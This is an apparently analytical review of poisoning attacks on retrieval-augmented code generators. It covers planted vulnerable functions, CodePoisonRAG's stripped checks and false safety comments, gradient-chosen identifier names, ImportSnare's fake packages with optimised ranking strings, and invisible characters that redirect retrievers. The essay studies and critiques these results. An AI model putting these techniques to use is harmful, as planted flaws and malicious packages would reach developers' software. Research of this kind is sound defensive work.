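A code generator that retrieves vulnerable code often repeats the weakness in its output, as long as the retrieved code does what the user asked for. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, added one vulnerable function per query to a clean knowledge base. The share of vulnerable outputs from CodeLlama, a language model for code, rose from 29% to 48%, although the attack changed neither the model nor the retriever.

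### From a request to generated code

Retrieval-augmented code generation (RACG) gives a language model existing code to work from. According to *An Empirical Study of Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), similar snippets in the prompt can make generated code more accurate. But *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports that retrieval doesn't help on every topic, and that much of the gain comes from choosing well among the candidates.

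Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, describe the process for a request q and a knowledge base C as follows:

R = Retrieve(q, C, K)

E = Rerank(q, R, k)

y = LLM(q, E)

The retriever picks K candidates, and a reranker, if there is one, keeps the best k. The system puts these k snippets in the prompt with the request, and the language model writes the code y.

Suppose a developer asks for a function that returns a log file by name. The retriever compares the request with every snippet in the knowledge base and returns, say, 20 candidates. The reranker reads each one together with the request and keeps three. The language model then writes a function using those three as context. If one of them opens whatever path the user supplies, the new function may do the same.

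The attack therefore succeeds only if the planted snippet reaches the prompt and the model reproduces its weakness:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(weakness reproduced, given retrieved)

In ordinary code search, a developer reads the planted snippet and decides whether to use it. A code generator instead puts the snippet in a language model's prompt, and the developer may see only the model's rewritten version. If the snippet reaches the prompt for 40% of requests and the model reproduces the weakness in half of those cases, the attack succeeds for 20% of requests.

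Neither condition requires a trained trigger. Code that does what the request describes already ranks high, whether or not it is safe, so it does not need a backdoor to raise its rank. Attackers can also add text designed to raise a snippet's rank, but the two attacks described here rely mainly on the code itself.

Li and colleagues' backdoored retriever led GPT-4o to produce vulnerable code in more than 40% of targeted cases. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the rate was 42% with an ordinary retriever and one added function per query, up from 26% with a clean knowledge base. The experiments used different data, so the similar rates don't mean that the attacks are equally strong. But Lin and colleagues' result shows that an attacker can get a high rate of vulnerable output without modifying the retriever.

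### One vulnerable function per query

Lin and colleagues needed a safe and a vulnerable version of each function, so they used ReposVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities and their fixes. After filtering, they had 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python. They used a description of each function as the query. Where a function had no comment, a language model wrote the description from the fixed version. In a manual check of samples, 86% of these model-written descriptions were accurate.

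The clean knowledge base contains the fixed version of every function. In Scenario I, the attacker knows the query in advance, perhaps from a project's public requirements or code reviews. The attacker doesn't know which retriever the victim uses, so they use their own embedding model to find the vulnerable functions closest to the query, then add one to nine of them to the knowledge base. The closest one should usually be the vulnerable version of the function the query describes.

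The victim's system retrieves code with either JINA, an embedding model, or BM25, which scores snippets by the words they share with the query. In the main tests, the generator receives only the first result.

To measure how often vulnerable code gets through, Lin and colleagues define the vulnerability rate in retrieved code (VRRC):

VRRC = (1/|Q|) Σ_{q ∈ Q} |V_q| / r

Q is the set of queries, r is the number of snippets retrieved for each query, and V_q is the set of vulnerable snippets among them. With r = 1, VRRC is the share of queries for which the generator received a vulnerable function. With r = 3, it is the share of all retrieved snippets that are vulnerable. If three queries retrieve two, one and no vulnerable snippets, VRRC is (2/3 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 33%, even though two of the three queries retrieved vulnerable code.

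The table shows the share of generated functions that were vulnerable with zero, one, or nine planted functions per query. The last row gives the VRRC.

| Generator | JINA, clean | JINA, one | JINA, nine | BM25, clean | BM25, one | BM25, nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| Llama-3 8B | 18% | 34% | 37% | 22% | 28% | 33% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 29% | 48% | 53% | 27% | 33% | 37% |
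| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% | 44% | 50% | 28% | 33% | 35% |
| VRRC | 0% | 38% | 42% | 0% | 5% | 7% |

Lin and colleagues write in their abstract that one poisoned example "can compromise up to 48% of the generated code". This overstates the effect, because 29% of CodeLlama's output was vulnerable before the attack, and the planted function accounts for the other 19 percentage points.

Those 19 points should come from the 38% of queries for which JINA returned the planted function. If nothing changed for the other queries, the function turned half of the affected outputs (19/38) from safe to vulnerable, raising the vulnerable share of those outputs from 29% to about 79%. The same estimate gives 68% for GPT-4o and 75% for DeepSeek-Coder, so these models usually reproduce the flaw once the vulnerable function is in the prompt.

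### The fixed version was still there

JINA returned the planted function for 38% of queries even though the knowledge base also contained the fixed version. Lin and colleagues report separately that JINA ranks the right function first for 79% of queries. Half of 79% is 39.5%, so the result is close to what a random choice between the two versions would give. This makes sense because a security fix often changes very little text. The excerpt that Lin and colleagues print from one fix shows a single condition added to an existing line.

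It also explains why extra planted functions raise the VRRC so little. The first is about as likely to be retrieved as its fixed version. The next eight are mostly vulnerable versions of other functions, which match the query less closely, and together they add only four points.

These planted functions are real code that was once part of software projects, so a knowledge base built from old copies of those projects would contain some of them even without an attacker.

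Outputs resemble the fixed function far more closely when JINA retrieves the example than when BM25 does. With a clean knowledge base, CodeLlama's outputs score 0.77 against the fixed function with JINA and 0.17 with BM25 on CrystalBLEU, a measure of code similarity that runs from 0 to 1. BM25 ranks the right function first for only 14% of queries, so CodeLlama usually has to work from a different function. The generator evidently copies a good match when it receives one. A real knowledge base would seldom contain the exact function a developer wants, so both the copying and the attack could be weaker in practice.

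Poisoning hardly changes the similarity scores, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the generated code still works as requested. This is weak evidence, because a vulnerable function and its fixed version have nearly the same text and would get nearly the same score. A small error that broke the function would also barely change the score.

### Word matching and three examples

BM25 looks much safer in these tests because it rarely retrieves the planted function. But it also rarely retrieves the right function, so its users would lose most of the benefit of retrieval. However, *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal* (2026) finds that BM25 does well on software engineering tasks, partly because it matches specific algorithm names and error messages. Where BM25 is good at finding the right code, it should also find vulnerable versions of that code.

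The BM25 results also show a larger rise in vulnerable outputs than the retrieved planted code can explain. With nine planted functions per query, only 7% of queries retrieved a vulnerable one, so even if every such retrieval had turned a safe output into a vulnerable one, the vulnerability rate would have risen by only about 7 points. It rose by 11 points for Llama-3 and 10 for CodeLlama. Adding functions may slightly change which safe function BM25 ranks first, and the assessment of the outputs may vary between runs. Differences of a few points in these tables may therefore have nothing to do with the planted code.

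Lin and colleagues also tried giving the generator three retrieved functions instead of one, with five planted functions per query. With JINA, the VRRC rose from 41% to 44%, and the average vulnerability rate of the four generators rose from 46% to 49%. Llama-3's rate rose most, from 37% to 42%. The clean average with one example is 24.5%, but they report no clean rate for three. Three safe examples might make the output safer than one does, so the attack may have had a larger effect than these totals suggest.

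### An attacker who doesn't know the queries

In Scenario II, the attacker sees the knowledge base but not the queries. They sort its functions into clusters of similar code and pick the ones nearest the centre of each cluster, hoping that typical functions will match more queries. For each of these, they plant the most similar vulnerable function. The poisoning rate here is the number of planted functions as a share of the original knowledge base.

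| Poisoning rate | Planted functions, approximately | VRRC, JINA | GPT-4o | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 26% | 29% |
| 20% | 2,410 | 9% | 32% | 36% |
| 40% | 4,820 | 18% | 35% | 40% |
| 60% | 7,230 | 27% | 38% | 44% |
| 80% | 9,640 | 35% | 41% | 47% |
| 100% | 12,053 | 42% | 47% | 52% |

Choosing typical functions seems to give the attacker almost no advantage. VRRC rises nearly in proportion to the number of planted functions, by 9 points for the first fifth and 7 for the last. If typical functions matched many more queries, the first fifth would have raised VRRC much more than each later fifth. Each planted function apparently affects few queries other than the one for its fixed version.

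Seven planted functions in Scenario I produce a VRRC of 42%, and Scenario II reaches the same figure only at a poisoning rate of 100%. Lin and colleagues conclude that hiding developers' intentions makes poisoning much harder. They are right, but comparing seven with 12,053 exaggerates the difference, because the seven functions target one query and each query in Scenario I gets its own set. Covering all 12,053 queries this way would also take thousands of functions. Knowing the query saves the attacker so much effort because they can ignore all the others.

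A poisoning rate of 20% is already unrealistic for a large public collection, since the attacker would have to supply one function for every five in it. That effort would raise CodeLlama's vulnerability rate by seven percentage points.

### How reliable are these rates?

Lin and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to decide whether each output was vulnerable. The model first compared the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function and described the weakness, then checked the generated code for it. In a test on the dataset's own pairs, it recognised 72% to 80% of the vulnerable functions, depending on the programming language. The reported accuracy implies that it also wrongly flagged 12% to 18% of the fixed ones.

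Many of the outputs judged vulnerable with the clean knowledge base could therefore be false positives. Llama-3's rate of 18% with that knowledge base and JINA is not far above the rate that might result from the judge's errors if every output were safe.

Random errors like these make a real difference look smaller. On average, the judge catches roughly 74% of the vulnerable code in the dataset and wrongly flags roughly 14% of the safe code. If it is equally accurate on generated code, a true rise of 10 points would be measured as 10 × (0.74 − 0.14) = 6 points, and CodeLlama's measured rise of 19 points would correspond to a true rise of about 32.

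Another feature of the judging could inflate the results instead. The judge looks for the weakness associated with the query's own function and for the weaknesses of any vulnerable functions the system retrieved. It can therefore have more weaknesses to look for in a poisoned run than in a clean one, and so more chances to raise a false alarm. This should matter little in Scenario I with one planted function, because the two weaknesses will often be the same, but it could matter somewhat more in Scenario II.

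### Vulnerable code for a different task

*SoK* (2025), a review of security in AI coding tools, describes experiments that seem to contradict these results. The researchers showed six language models 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions and, as a control, the patched versions. On average, 48.7% of the outputs were vulnerable after a vulnerable example and 45.4% after a patched one. The difference was not statistically significant for any model. The researchers conclude that models don't learn vulnerabilities from code in their context.

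But the main prompt told the model to write a function for a different problem in a different domain. Other versions asked for a similar function or told the model to follow the example's coding patterns exactly, and the results were similar. None of them asked for the function that the example already implements, which is the situation the model faces when a retriever works well.

Both studies tested GPT-4o. In *SoK*, its vulnerability rate was 46.5% after a vulnerable example and 45.5% after a patched one. In Lin and colleagues' tests, planting one function per query raised the rate from 26% to 42%, even though most queries didn't retrieve that function. The studies used different data and judges, but the contrast suggests that the model copies a flaw when the surrounding code is useful for the task, rather than picking up a general habit of writing unsafe code.

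A small effect on other tasks is still possible. All six models in *SoK* had a rate 1.0 to 5.5 points higher after vulnerable examples, and 200 functions are too few to reliably detect differences of that size.

Lin and colleagues also found more vulnerable outputs when the retrieved code was closer to the query. In Scenario I, with both retrievers combined, the average rate was 28% for the least similar examples and 53% for the most similar. This fits the same explanation but doesn't prove it, because the share of vulnerable examples also rose, from 8% to 42%, and the paper doesn't give clean rates for each level of similarity. The rate also varied by type of weakness, from 36% for unrestricted file uploads to 79% for cross-site request forgery, an attack that sends unwanted requests from a logged-in user's browser. These figures don't show which flaws spread most easily from retrieved code,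 because the paper doesn't give a clean rate for each type.

Even without poisoning, code generators can produce vulnerable code at very high rates on some tasks. In *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025), researchers asked popular chatbots to write code, without mentioning security or supplying poisoned examples. Of the 80 answers, 76 contained code open to path traversal, a flaw that lets a user reach files outside the intended folder. Poisoning could have raised that rate only slightly.

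### Turning fixed code back into vulnerable code

In Lin and colleagues' attack, the attacker can plant only the vulnerabilities that a dataset contains, which may not include the flaw they want or a function that fits the request. In CodePoisonRAG, the attacker instead picks a task that developers are likely to request, takes safe code for it, and inserts a vulnerability of their choice.

Gadey and colleagues treat a weakness as a path through the program from where untrusted data enters to an operation that the data can misuse, such as opening a file or running a database query. In safe code, a check along the path stops dangerous values. The attacker removes or replaces that check and leaves the rest of the function mostly unchanged. In one example, a function for downloading log files first checks that the requested name stays inside the log folder. The planted version only strips spaces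 from the ends of the name, so a request can reach files outside the folder.

The attacker then adds a false comment saying that the code is safe. For path traversal, it reads "All file paths are validated and normalized". The comment might lead the language model to treat the code as safe, and it could help the snippet match requests that mention security.

The researchers made 85 snippets, each for a different request, covering ten types of weakness. They wrote the 65 Java snippets by hand and produced the 20 C snippets with the help of a language model. They then added all 85 to an index of 12,053 fixed functions from ReposVul, so the poisoned snippets made up 0.7% of the index. The system retrieved candidates with the same JINA embedding model that Lin and colleagues used, rescored them with a cross-encoder, and gave the top three to the generator.

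All 85 snippets reached the top three for their requests. The reranker didn't stop them, because it scores how well code fits a request and these snippets were made to fit. Another language model, GLM-5.1, then checked each output for the weakness that the attacker had chosen. It found that weakness in 68 of 85 outputs from Qwen 3.5 9B, 79 from CodeLlama 13B and 68 from DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B. These systems had no defence. CodeGuarder, a tool that adds security advice to the prompt, reduced those counts but didn't stop the attack.

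For CodeLlama, the researchers also ran the experiment with the false comments removed from the planted snippets, and again with safe snippets in place of the planted ones. The table gives the number of vulnerable outputs.

| Weakness | Requests | CodeLlama, clean | CodeLlama, no false comments | CodeLlama, full attack | Qwen, full attack | DeepSeek-Coder, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
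| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 10 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Access outside a memory buffer (CWE-119) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
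| Copying without checking size (CWE-120) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 10 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 25 | 77 | 79 | 68 | 68 |

The vulnerable code causes nearly all of the increase in vulnerable outputs, raising the number from 25 to 77. The false comments add only two more, both SQL injections. Gadey and colleagues present the comments as one of the attack's two main parts, but a difference of two cases in 85 could easily be chance. The test doesn't cover other models or systems with a defence, where the comments might matter more.

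The attack's effect varies by weakness. For code injection, it raised the number of vulnerable outputs from CodeLlama from one in ten to ten in ten. For cross-site scripting, CodeLlama wrote six vulnerable functions out of ten even without planted code. For unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, the number rose only from three to five. Gadey and colleagues suggest that models often replace this pattern with a safer one.

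There are no clean results for Qwen or DeepSeek-Coder, so it's unclear how many of each model's 68 vulnerable outputs the attack caused. If their clean rates were like CodeLlama's, the attack would have caused about 43 per model.

### Why the two success rates differ

In Lin and colleagues' experiment with one planted function per query, CodeLlama's vulnerability rate was 48%, compared with 93% in Gadey and colleagues' experiment. Most of this gap comes from retrieval, because Gadey and colleagues' snippets always reached the prompt, while Lin and colleagues' did so for only 38% of queries. When a planted function did reach the prompt in Lin and colleagues' test, CodeLlama's estimated rate was about 79%, compared with Gadey and colleagues' 93%. For DeepSeek-Coder, the corresponding rates are about 75% and 80%.

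An obvious reason for the difference in retrieval is the number of snippets retrieved. Lin and colleagues' planted function had to rank first, ahead of its fixed version, while a snippet in the later test could rank third and still count. The request used to test that snippet also described the task the researchers had made it for.

Gadey and colleagues compare the two attacks on the four weakness types both studies cover. For CodeLlama, they report an average success rate of 97% for their own attack and 67% for Lin and colleagues'. Both figures count only cases where vulnerable code reached the prompt, so they don't reflect how often each attack gets that code retrieved. But the studies used different requests and judging models, and Lin and colleagues' figures combine results from both retrievers. Elsewhere, Gadey and colleagues give 48% as the average success rate of Lin and colleagues'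 attack, although that is CodeLlama's total vulnerability rate and includes the 29% found with a clean knowledge base.

### Did the planted snippets compete with their originals?

Gadey and colleagues don't say outright whether the knowledge base also contained the safe original of each planted snippet. They made the snippets from fixed functions in ReposVul, and their clean knowledge base consists of 12,053 fixed functions from ReposVul, the same number Lin and colleagues had in total. This suggests that the originals were included. But Gadey and colleagues also describe adding the safe counterparts in the clean version of the experiment, which would be unnecessary if the knowledge base already contained them.

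If the originals were present, the result is more worrying, because the generator may have received both the safe and the vulnerable version and still reproduced the flaw. If they were absent, each planted snippet may have been the only good match for its request, and the attack would be harder in a knowledge base that already had good code for the same task. Either way, all 85 snippets could reach the top three without outranking their originals, because there was room for both.

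The similarity scores raise another doubt. On CodeBLEU, another measure of code similarity, Qwen's outputs average 0.594 against the planted snippets but only 0.169 against the safe functions the researchers say they started from. If a planted snippet differed from its original by one changed check, as in the log-file example, any output similar to one would also be similar to the other. Many of the planted snippets must therefore differ from their safe counterparts by much more than the weakness.

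The safe counterparts may have matched the requests less closely than the planted snippets did, which would have made CodeLlama rely more on its own knowledge in the clean condition. Some of the difference between 25 and 77 vulnerable outputs might then be due to match quality rather than the planted flaw. A stricter test would repair only the weakness in each planted snippet and run the same request again.

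### Requests that the attacker didn't expect

The 85 planted snippets had much less effect on unexpected requests. Gadey and colleagues took 50 tasks from CyberSecEval, a security benchmark for language models, without matching them to anything in the knowledge base. Planted snippets reached the top three for eight of these tasks, and six of the eight outputs had the weakness. The attack therefore succeeded for 12% of the unexpected requests, compared with 80% to 93% of the expected ones.

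Even 12% may be too high an estimate for ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks that covered the same types of weakness as their snippets. There is also no baseline rate without poisoning for the eight tasks, so some of the six might have been vulnerable anyway. CodeLlama wrote vulnerable code for 25 of the 85 main requests without poisoning.

An attacker who wants results like those in the main test has to guess what people will ask for. This is easier for common tasks, such as downloading a file or looking up a database record, but a large knowledge base is likely to contain many safe examples of those tasks. Gadey and colleagues assume that the victim's knowledge base will include the source where the attacker published the snippets, and Lin and colleagues make a similar assumption.

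The rates also depend on the judge. When Gadey and colleagues replaced GLM-5.1 with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 as the judge of the same Qwen outputs, the success rate rose from 80% to 100%. This does little to confirm their claim that the attack works whichever model does the judging, because a judge that labels every output vulnerable might also label safe code vulnerable. They prefer GLM-5.1 because it is larger and more cautious, which is reasonable, but the 80% still rests on one model's judgement.

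The generators in the CodePoisonRAG tests are small, with 9 to 16 billion parameters, compared with 235 billion for the Qwen3 model in *SoK*'s experiments. The CodePoisonRAG researchers also switched off built-in reasoning, so the models answered without first working through the problem. A model that reasons might notice that a comment describes a check missing from the code, or it might still trust the example. *SoK* tested three reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the vulnerable code they received was for a different task. Of the large commercial models in these three studies, only GPT-4o, tested by Lin and colleagues, received vulnerable code for the function it had to write.

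## Can text added to a document or a query steer the retriever?

Added or altered text can steer an unpoisoned retriever, because every token in a text affects its embedding. An attacker can reword a snippet without changing its behaviour, moving its embedding towards the queries they expect. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this by renaming variables and functions in Python code unrelated to a chosen query. The new names raised the code's similarity to that query in about 99% of cases, even on retrievers that the researchers hadn't used to pick the names.

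A learned trigger such as BADCODE's `wb` works only on a poisoned model. Task-matched code like that of Gadey and colleagues needs neither a poisoned model nor optimised text, but it ranks high only for requests that it answers. Text shaped to steer the retriever also works on an unaltered model, and it can raise the rank of code that doesn't answer the request.

### Choosing names that move the embedding

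An attacker could try names at random and keep those that raise the similarity, but each try means running the model again. The gradient offers a shortcut. Here the weights stay fixed, and the gradient shows how the similarity would respond to a change in the input. If a name contains the token "old", the predicted effect of replacing it with "new" is

change ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

where e is a token's input vector and g is the gradient, summed over every place where the token occurs in that name. Suppose g is (0.2, −0.1) and the old token's vector is (1, 0). A candidate at (2, 1) gives a predicted change of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and one at (2, −1) gives 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the attacker picks the second.

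Wang and colleagues add a small bonus for tokens that resemble a word in the query. They also keep naming conventions such as underscores and rename every occurrence of an identifier consistently so that the program still works.

Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals. *RobustMask* (2025), a paper on defending text rankers, notes that early ranking attacks mostly assumed this access and that newer ones often don't need it. Wang and colleagues take the gradients from a small public model, CodeT5+ with 110 million parameters, and test the renamed code on larger models, including Nomic-embed-code, which has 7 billion parameters, and Voyage-code-3, a commercial model whose internals are secret.

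The table compares the average rise in similarity with the gap the attacker must close, which is the average similarity of the right function minus that of irrelevant code.

| Retriever | Python, gap | Python, rise | C++, gap | C++, rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ (used to pick the names) | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| OASIS | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
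| Voyage-code-3 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Renaming brings irrelevant code most or all of the way to the level of the right function in Python, but only about halfway in C++ on the three unseen models.

### From similarity to rank

The headline result is a fall in mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of "up to 77%", meaning percentage points. Voyage-code-3's MRR fell from 0.871 to 0.095, a relative fall of 89%. But each query had its own list of 500 snippets, 50 of which the researchers had altered to match that query, and no attacker could do that for every search. With five altered snippets per query, Voyage-code-3 ranked the right function first for 21% of queries, down from 79%, but almost always ranked it in the top ten.

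A more realistic test used one index of 500 snippets for 20 queries, with one altered snippet per query. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) fell from 0.79 to 0.41 on CodeT5+, from 0.79 to 0.67 on OASIS and from 0.81 to 0.67 on Nomic-embed-code. If each displaced function dropped from first to second place, the altered snippet ranked first in about 15 of the 20 searches on CodeT5+ and five or six on the other two. When each altered snippet targeted four queries, MRR fell by only 0.04 to 0.06.

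These figures measure the rank of the correct function, not of the planted one, so they don't give an ASR@k. An altered snippet ranked second, behind the correct function, wouldn't lower the MRR, but a developer would still see it.

The attacker doesn't need the exact wording of the query. When Wang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the queries, the renamed code kept most of its gain on the Python data. With Voyage-code-3, the average rise was 0.25 for the paraphrases and 0.27 for the original queries.

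Much of the effect comes from using words like those in the query. The average rise on Nomic-embed-code was 0.35 without the gradient, about 90% of the full attack's, but 0.23 without the bonus for query-like words. An attacker may therefore get most of the benefit just by writing a function whose names fit the request, which is hard to distinguish from writing code that matches the task.

The experiment measured how far renaming can move code in the rankings, but not how often anyone would adopt a vulnerability, because the renamed functions were irrelevant to the queries and contained no planted weakness. Language models that read the code also made more mistakes. With two renamed functions among the candidates, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy at picking the right Python function fell from 96% to 81%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 95% to 79%. Names that ignored normal conventions fooled these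 models much less, with accuracy at 93% and 91% respectively.

### A fake package in the documentation

In *ImportSnare* (2025), Ye, Su and Qian poison documentation and code examples to make the generator import a package that the attacker controls, such as `matplotlib_safe` in place of the plotting library `matplotlib`. A developer who runs the program gets a missing-package error, installs the package, and runs the attacker's code, even if the generated program has no other vulnerability.

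The attacker has to get the poisoned documents retrieved and then persuade the language model to write the fake name. For retrieval, the researchers add a string of up to 20 tokens at the end of a line. They don't know the victim's queries, so they optimise the string for a sample of similar ones:

Δ* = argmax_Δ (1/n) Σᵢ cos( E(D ⊕ Δ), E(qᵢ) )

D is the document, Δ is the added string, E is the retriever's embedding, and q₁ to qₙ are the sample queries for which a clean retriever already returns D. The search uses gradients, as the renaming attack does, but tries different positions as well as different tokens. The resulting strings are gibberish. Ye and colleagues argue that readers will ignore them in a code document, which seems optimistic, and they didn't test this on people.

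To get the language model to use the fake package, the researchers added a comment beside the import that recommended the package as safer or more stable. They had several chatbots write candidate recommendations, translated these into other languages, and kept whichever made a small local model, Llama 3.2 3B, most likely to write the fake name. The comment also shifted the document's embedding, so they then adjusted the ranking string again.

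In the main tests, the general-purpose retriever gte-base-en-v1.5 passed ten documents to the generator. The table shows what share of the database was poisoned, how many of the ten documents were poisoned on average, and how often each generator imported the fake package.

| Real package | Database poisoned | Poisoned in top ten | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
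|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python) | 0.15% | 7.42 | 3.2% | 67.7% | 9.7% | 27.4% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
| numpy (Python) | 0.17% | 4.82 | 1.5% | 19.4% | 20.9% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| pandas (Python) | 0.21% | 6.87 | 2.3% | 36.0% | 38.4% | 16.3% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| scraper (Rust) | 0.27% | 9.41 | 28.6% | 63.3% | 67.3% | 65.3% | 46.9% | 95.9% |
| uuid (JavaScript) | 2.81% | 1.69 | 0.0% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 10.3% | 3.8% | 5.1% |

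Ye and colleagues claim success rates of over 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, which are both used for plotting. For matplotlib, the rate passed 50% with only one of the six generators. For seaborn, two generators imported the fake name `malware_seaborn` for 53% of queries. No other fake name passed 50%, and `seaborn_safe` never exceeded 33%. The seaborn percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so the test probably had 15 queries, and 53% would be eight of them.

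Part of this success needs no optimisation. With a plain recommendation and no ranking string, GPT-4o-mini imported the fake matplotlib for 19.4% of queries, and about three of the ten retrieved documents were poisoned. Adding a ranking string from HotFlip, an older gradient method, raised the success rate to 38.7%, and the full attack reached 67.7%. The full attack did not beat the baselines for every package, although the researchers say it does substantially better for all of them. For the science library scipy, the plain recommendation succeeded for 29.4% of queries and the full attack for 23.5%. For `seaborn_safe`, HotFlip and the full attack tied at 33.3%.

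The abstract also says that the attack can succeed with 0.01% of the database poisoned, but that figure and the 50% success rate come from different tests. In the test with matplotlib and DeepSeek-V3, success began to rise at 0.01%, which corresponds to 3% of the documents that mention matplotlib. The setting also favoured the attacker, because the Python test queries came from the same benchmark as the attacker's sample queries and some of the documents in the database.

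### Characters that a reader can't see

Two texts can look identical on screen and still have different embeddings, because some characters, such as those that control how neighbouring symbols are joined, have no visible form of their own. A tokenizer that works on the stored bytes turns such a character into extra tokens, and the model combines their vectors with those of the other tokens.

A toy encoder that adds up token vectors shows how hidden characters can raise the rank of planted code. Suppose the clean query's vector is (1, 0, 0), the planted code's is (0, 1, 0), and each hidden character adds (0, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between the query and the planted code is 0. The right function has no hidden characters, and its similarity to the query is 0.8. Adding two hidden characters to the query changes its vector to (1, 0, 2) and lowers its similarity to the right function to 0.8/√5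 ≈ 0.36. Adding two to the planted code as well changes its vector to (0, 1, 2) and raises its similarity to the altered query to 4/5 = 0.8. The planted code then ranks above the right function, although its visible text has nothing in common with the query.

Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli (2025), in *RAG-Pull*, tested such changes to the query, the planted code, or both on SFR-Embedding-Code-2B, a code embedding model. An attacker might alter queries through a website that offers ready-made prompts, and code through a public repository. When changing only the query or only the code, the researchers used an automated search that needs similarity scores from the victim's retriever but no gradients. The table gives the share of queries for which the planted snippet ranked in the top five results.

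| Test set and planted code | Query altered | Code altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, downloads and runs a remote script | 23.4% | 17.2% | 100% |
| Java, downloads and runs a remote script | 99.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Python, command injection | 44.1% | 16.5% | 100% |
| Python, insecure password comparison | 5.0% | 1.9% | 100% |
| Python, SQL injection | 2.1% | 3.0% | 100% |
| Python, unsafe deserialisation | 1.9% | 3.1% | 100% |

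The toy calculation suggests why altering the code alone has so little effect. The right function's similarity stays at 0.8, so the planted snippet still has to exceed that. Altering the query lowers its similarity to all the legitimate code at once. Stambolic and colleagues give the same explanation, but they can't explain why Java queries were so much easier to redirect than Python ones.

The test sets held only 239 to 424 samples, and the planted code was often unrelated to the request. The command-injection snippet did best of the last four largely because it already ranked high for many queries. In another test, the researchers gave the retriever a safe and a vulnerable version of the same Java function. With clean queries, it ranked the safe version higher in about 80% of cases, though this figure may overstate how well it favors safe code, since a language model had written the queries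 from the safe versions. Adding two or three hidden characters to the query was enough to reverse the ranking in most cases. The vulnerable code in this test already matched the task, so the attacker needed to shift the ranking only slightly.

Codestral, the generator, didn't always copy planted code that reached its prompt. With both the document and the query altered and only one snippet retrieved, the planted Java code appeared in the output for 83.7% of queries. With five snippets, the rate fell to 8.8% because Codestral had legitimate code to use instead. The rate fell even though the prompt described the retrieved snippets as trusted and included an instruction to use them all. For insecure password comparison, however, the rate was still 55.4% with five snippets.

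Near-perfect retrieval thus requires an attacker to control both the query and the index, which is difficult. *EmoRAG* (2025) describes a variant with a visible trigger that doesn't require altering the query. The attacker puts an emoticon in a comment inside vulnerable code, and the snippet ranks higher when a user types the same emoticon. This attack can reach only people who put emoticons in coding requests.

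### Does the text work on another retriever?

An outsider seldom knows which retriever a tool uses, so text that works on only one retriever is much less useful. ImportSnare's strings lose most of their effect on other retrievers. The next table gives the average number of poisoned documents in the top ten, followed by the share of queries for which GPT-4o-mini imported the fake package. The last column shows results on the original retriever for the recommendation without a ranking string.

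| Package | gte (used for the string) | all-mpnet | bge | e5 | gte, no string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pandas | 6.87, 36.0% | 3.33, 30.2% | 1.74, 1.2% | 2.51, 15.1% | 2.70, 14.0% |
| scipy | 5.35, 23.5% | 2.47, 0.0% | 2.35, 17.6% | 1.65, 0.0% | 2.53, 29.4% |
| scikit-learn | 7.39, 45.2% | 3.45, 12.9% | 2.61, 0.0% | 2.97, 0.0% | 3.03, 12.9% |

On an unseen retriever, the optimised documents appear about as often as documents without a ranking string do on gte. This suggests that the string contributes almost nothing on an unseen retriever, and that the remaining successes come from ordinary relevance and the recommendation. Ye and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the attack still works, but less well. Results for documents without the string on the other three retrievers would settle this, but the researchers don't report them.

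The renaming attack transfers to other retrievers far better, probably because it relies on words related to the query. All code retrievers learn roughly what those words mean, whereas a meaningless string exploits the peculiarities of one model. Removing the query-like words reduced the rise by a fifth on CodeT5+ and by more than two fifths on Nomic-embed-code, which supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues leave the cause open but mention overlapping pre-training data as a possibility.

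Stambolic and colleagues claim that their attack transfers naturally between retrievers, but they tested only one. It can't transfer to every model because, as they acknowledge, many tokenizers replace hidden characters with a generic "unknown" token.

| Attack | What the attacker must know or control | Evidence on unseen retrievers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned trigger | The victim's training data or model | Does not apply, since the victim must use the poisoned model |
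| Task-matched code | The expected task | Worked on the one retriever tested, without access to it |
| Renamed identifiers | The meaning of the expected query, and a public code retriever | Carried over to three models, less well on C++ |
| ImportSnare | A sample of similar queries, and a public retriever | Sharp drop on three models |
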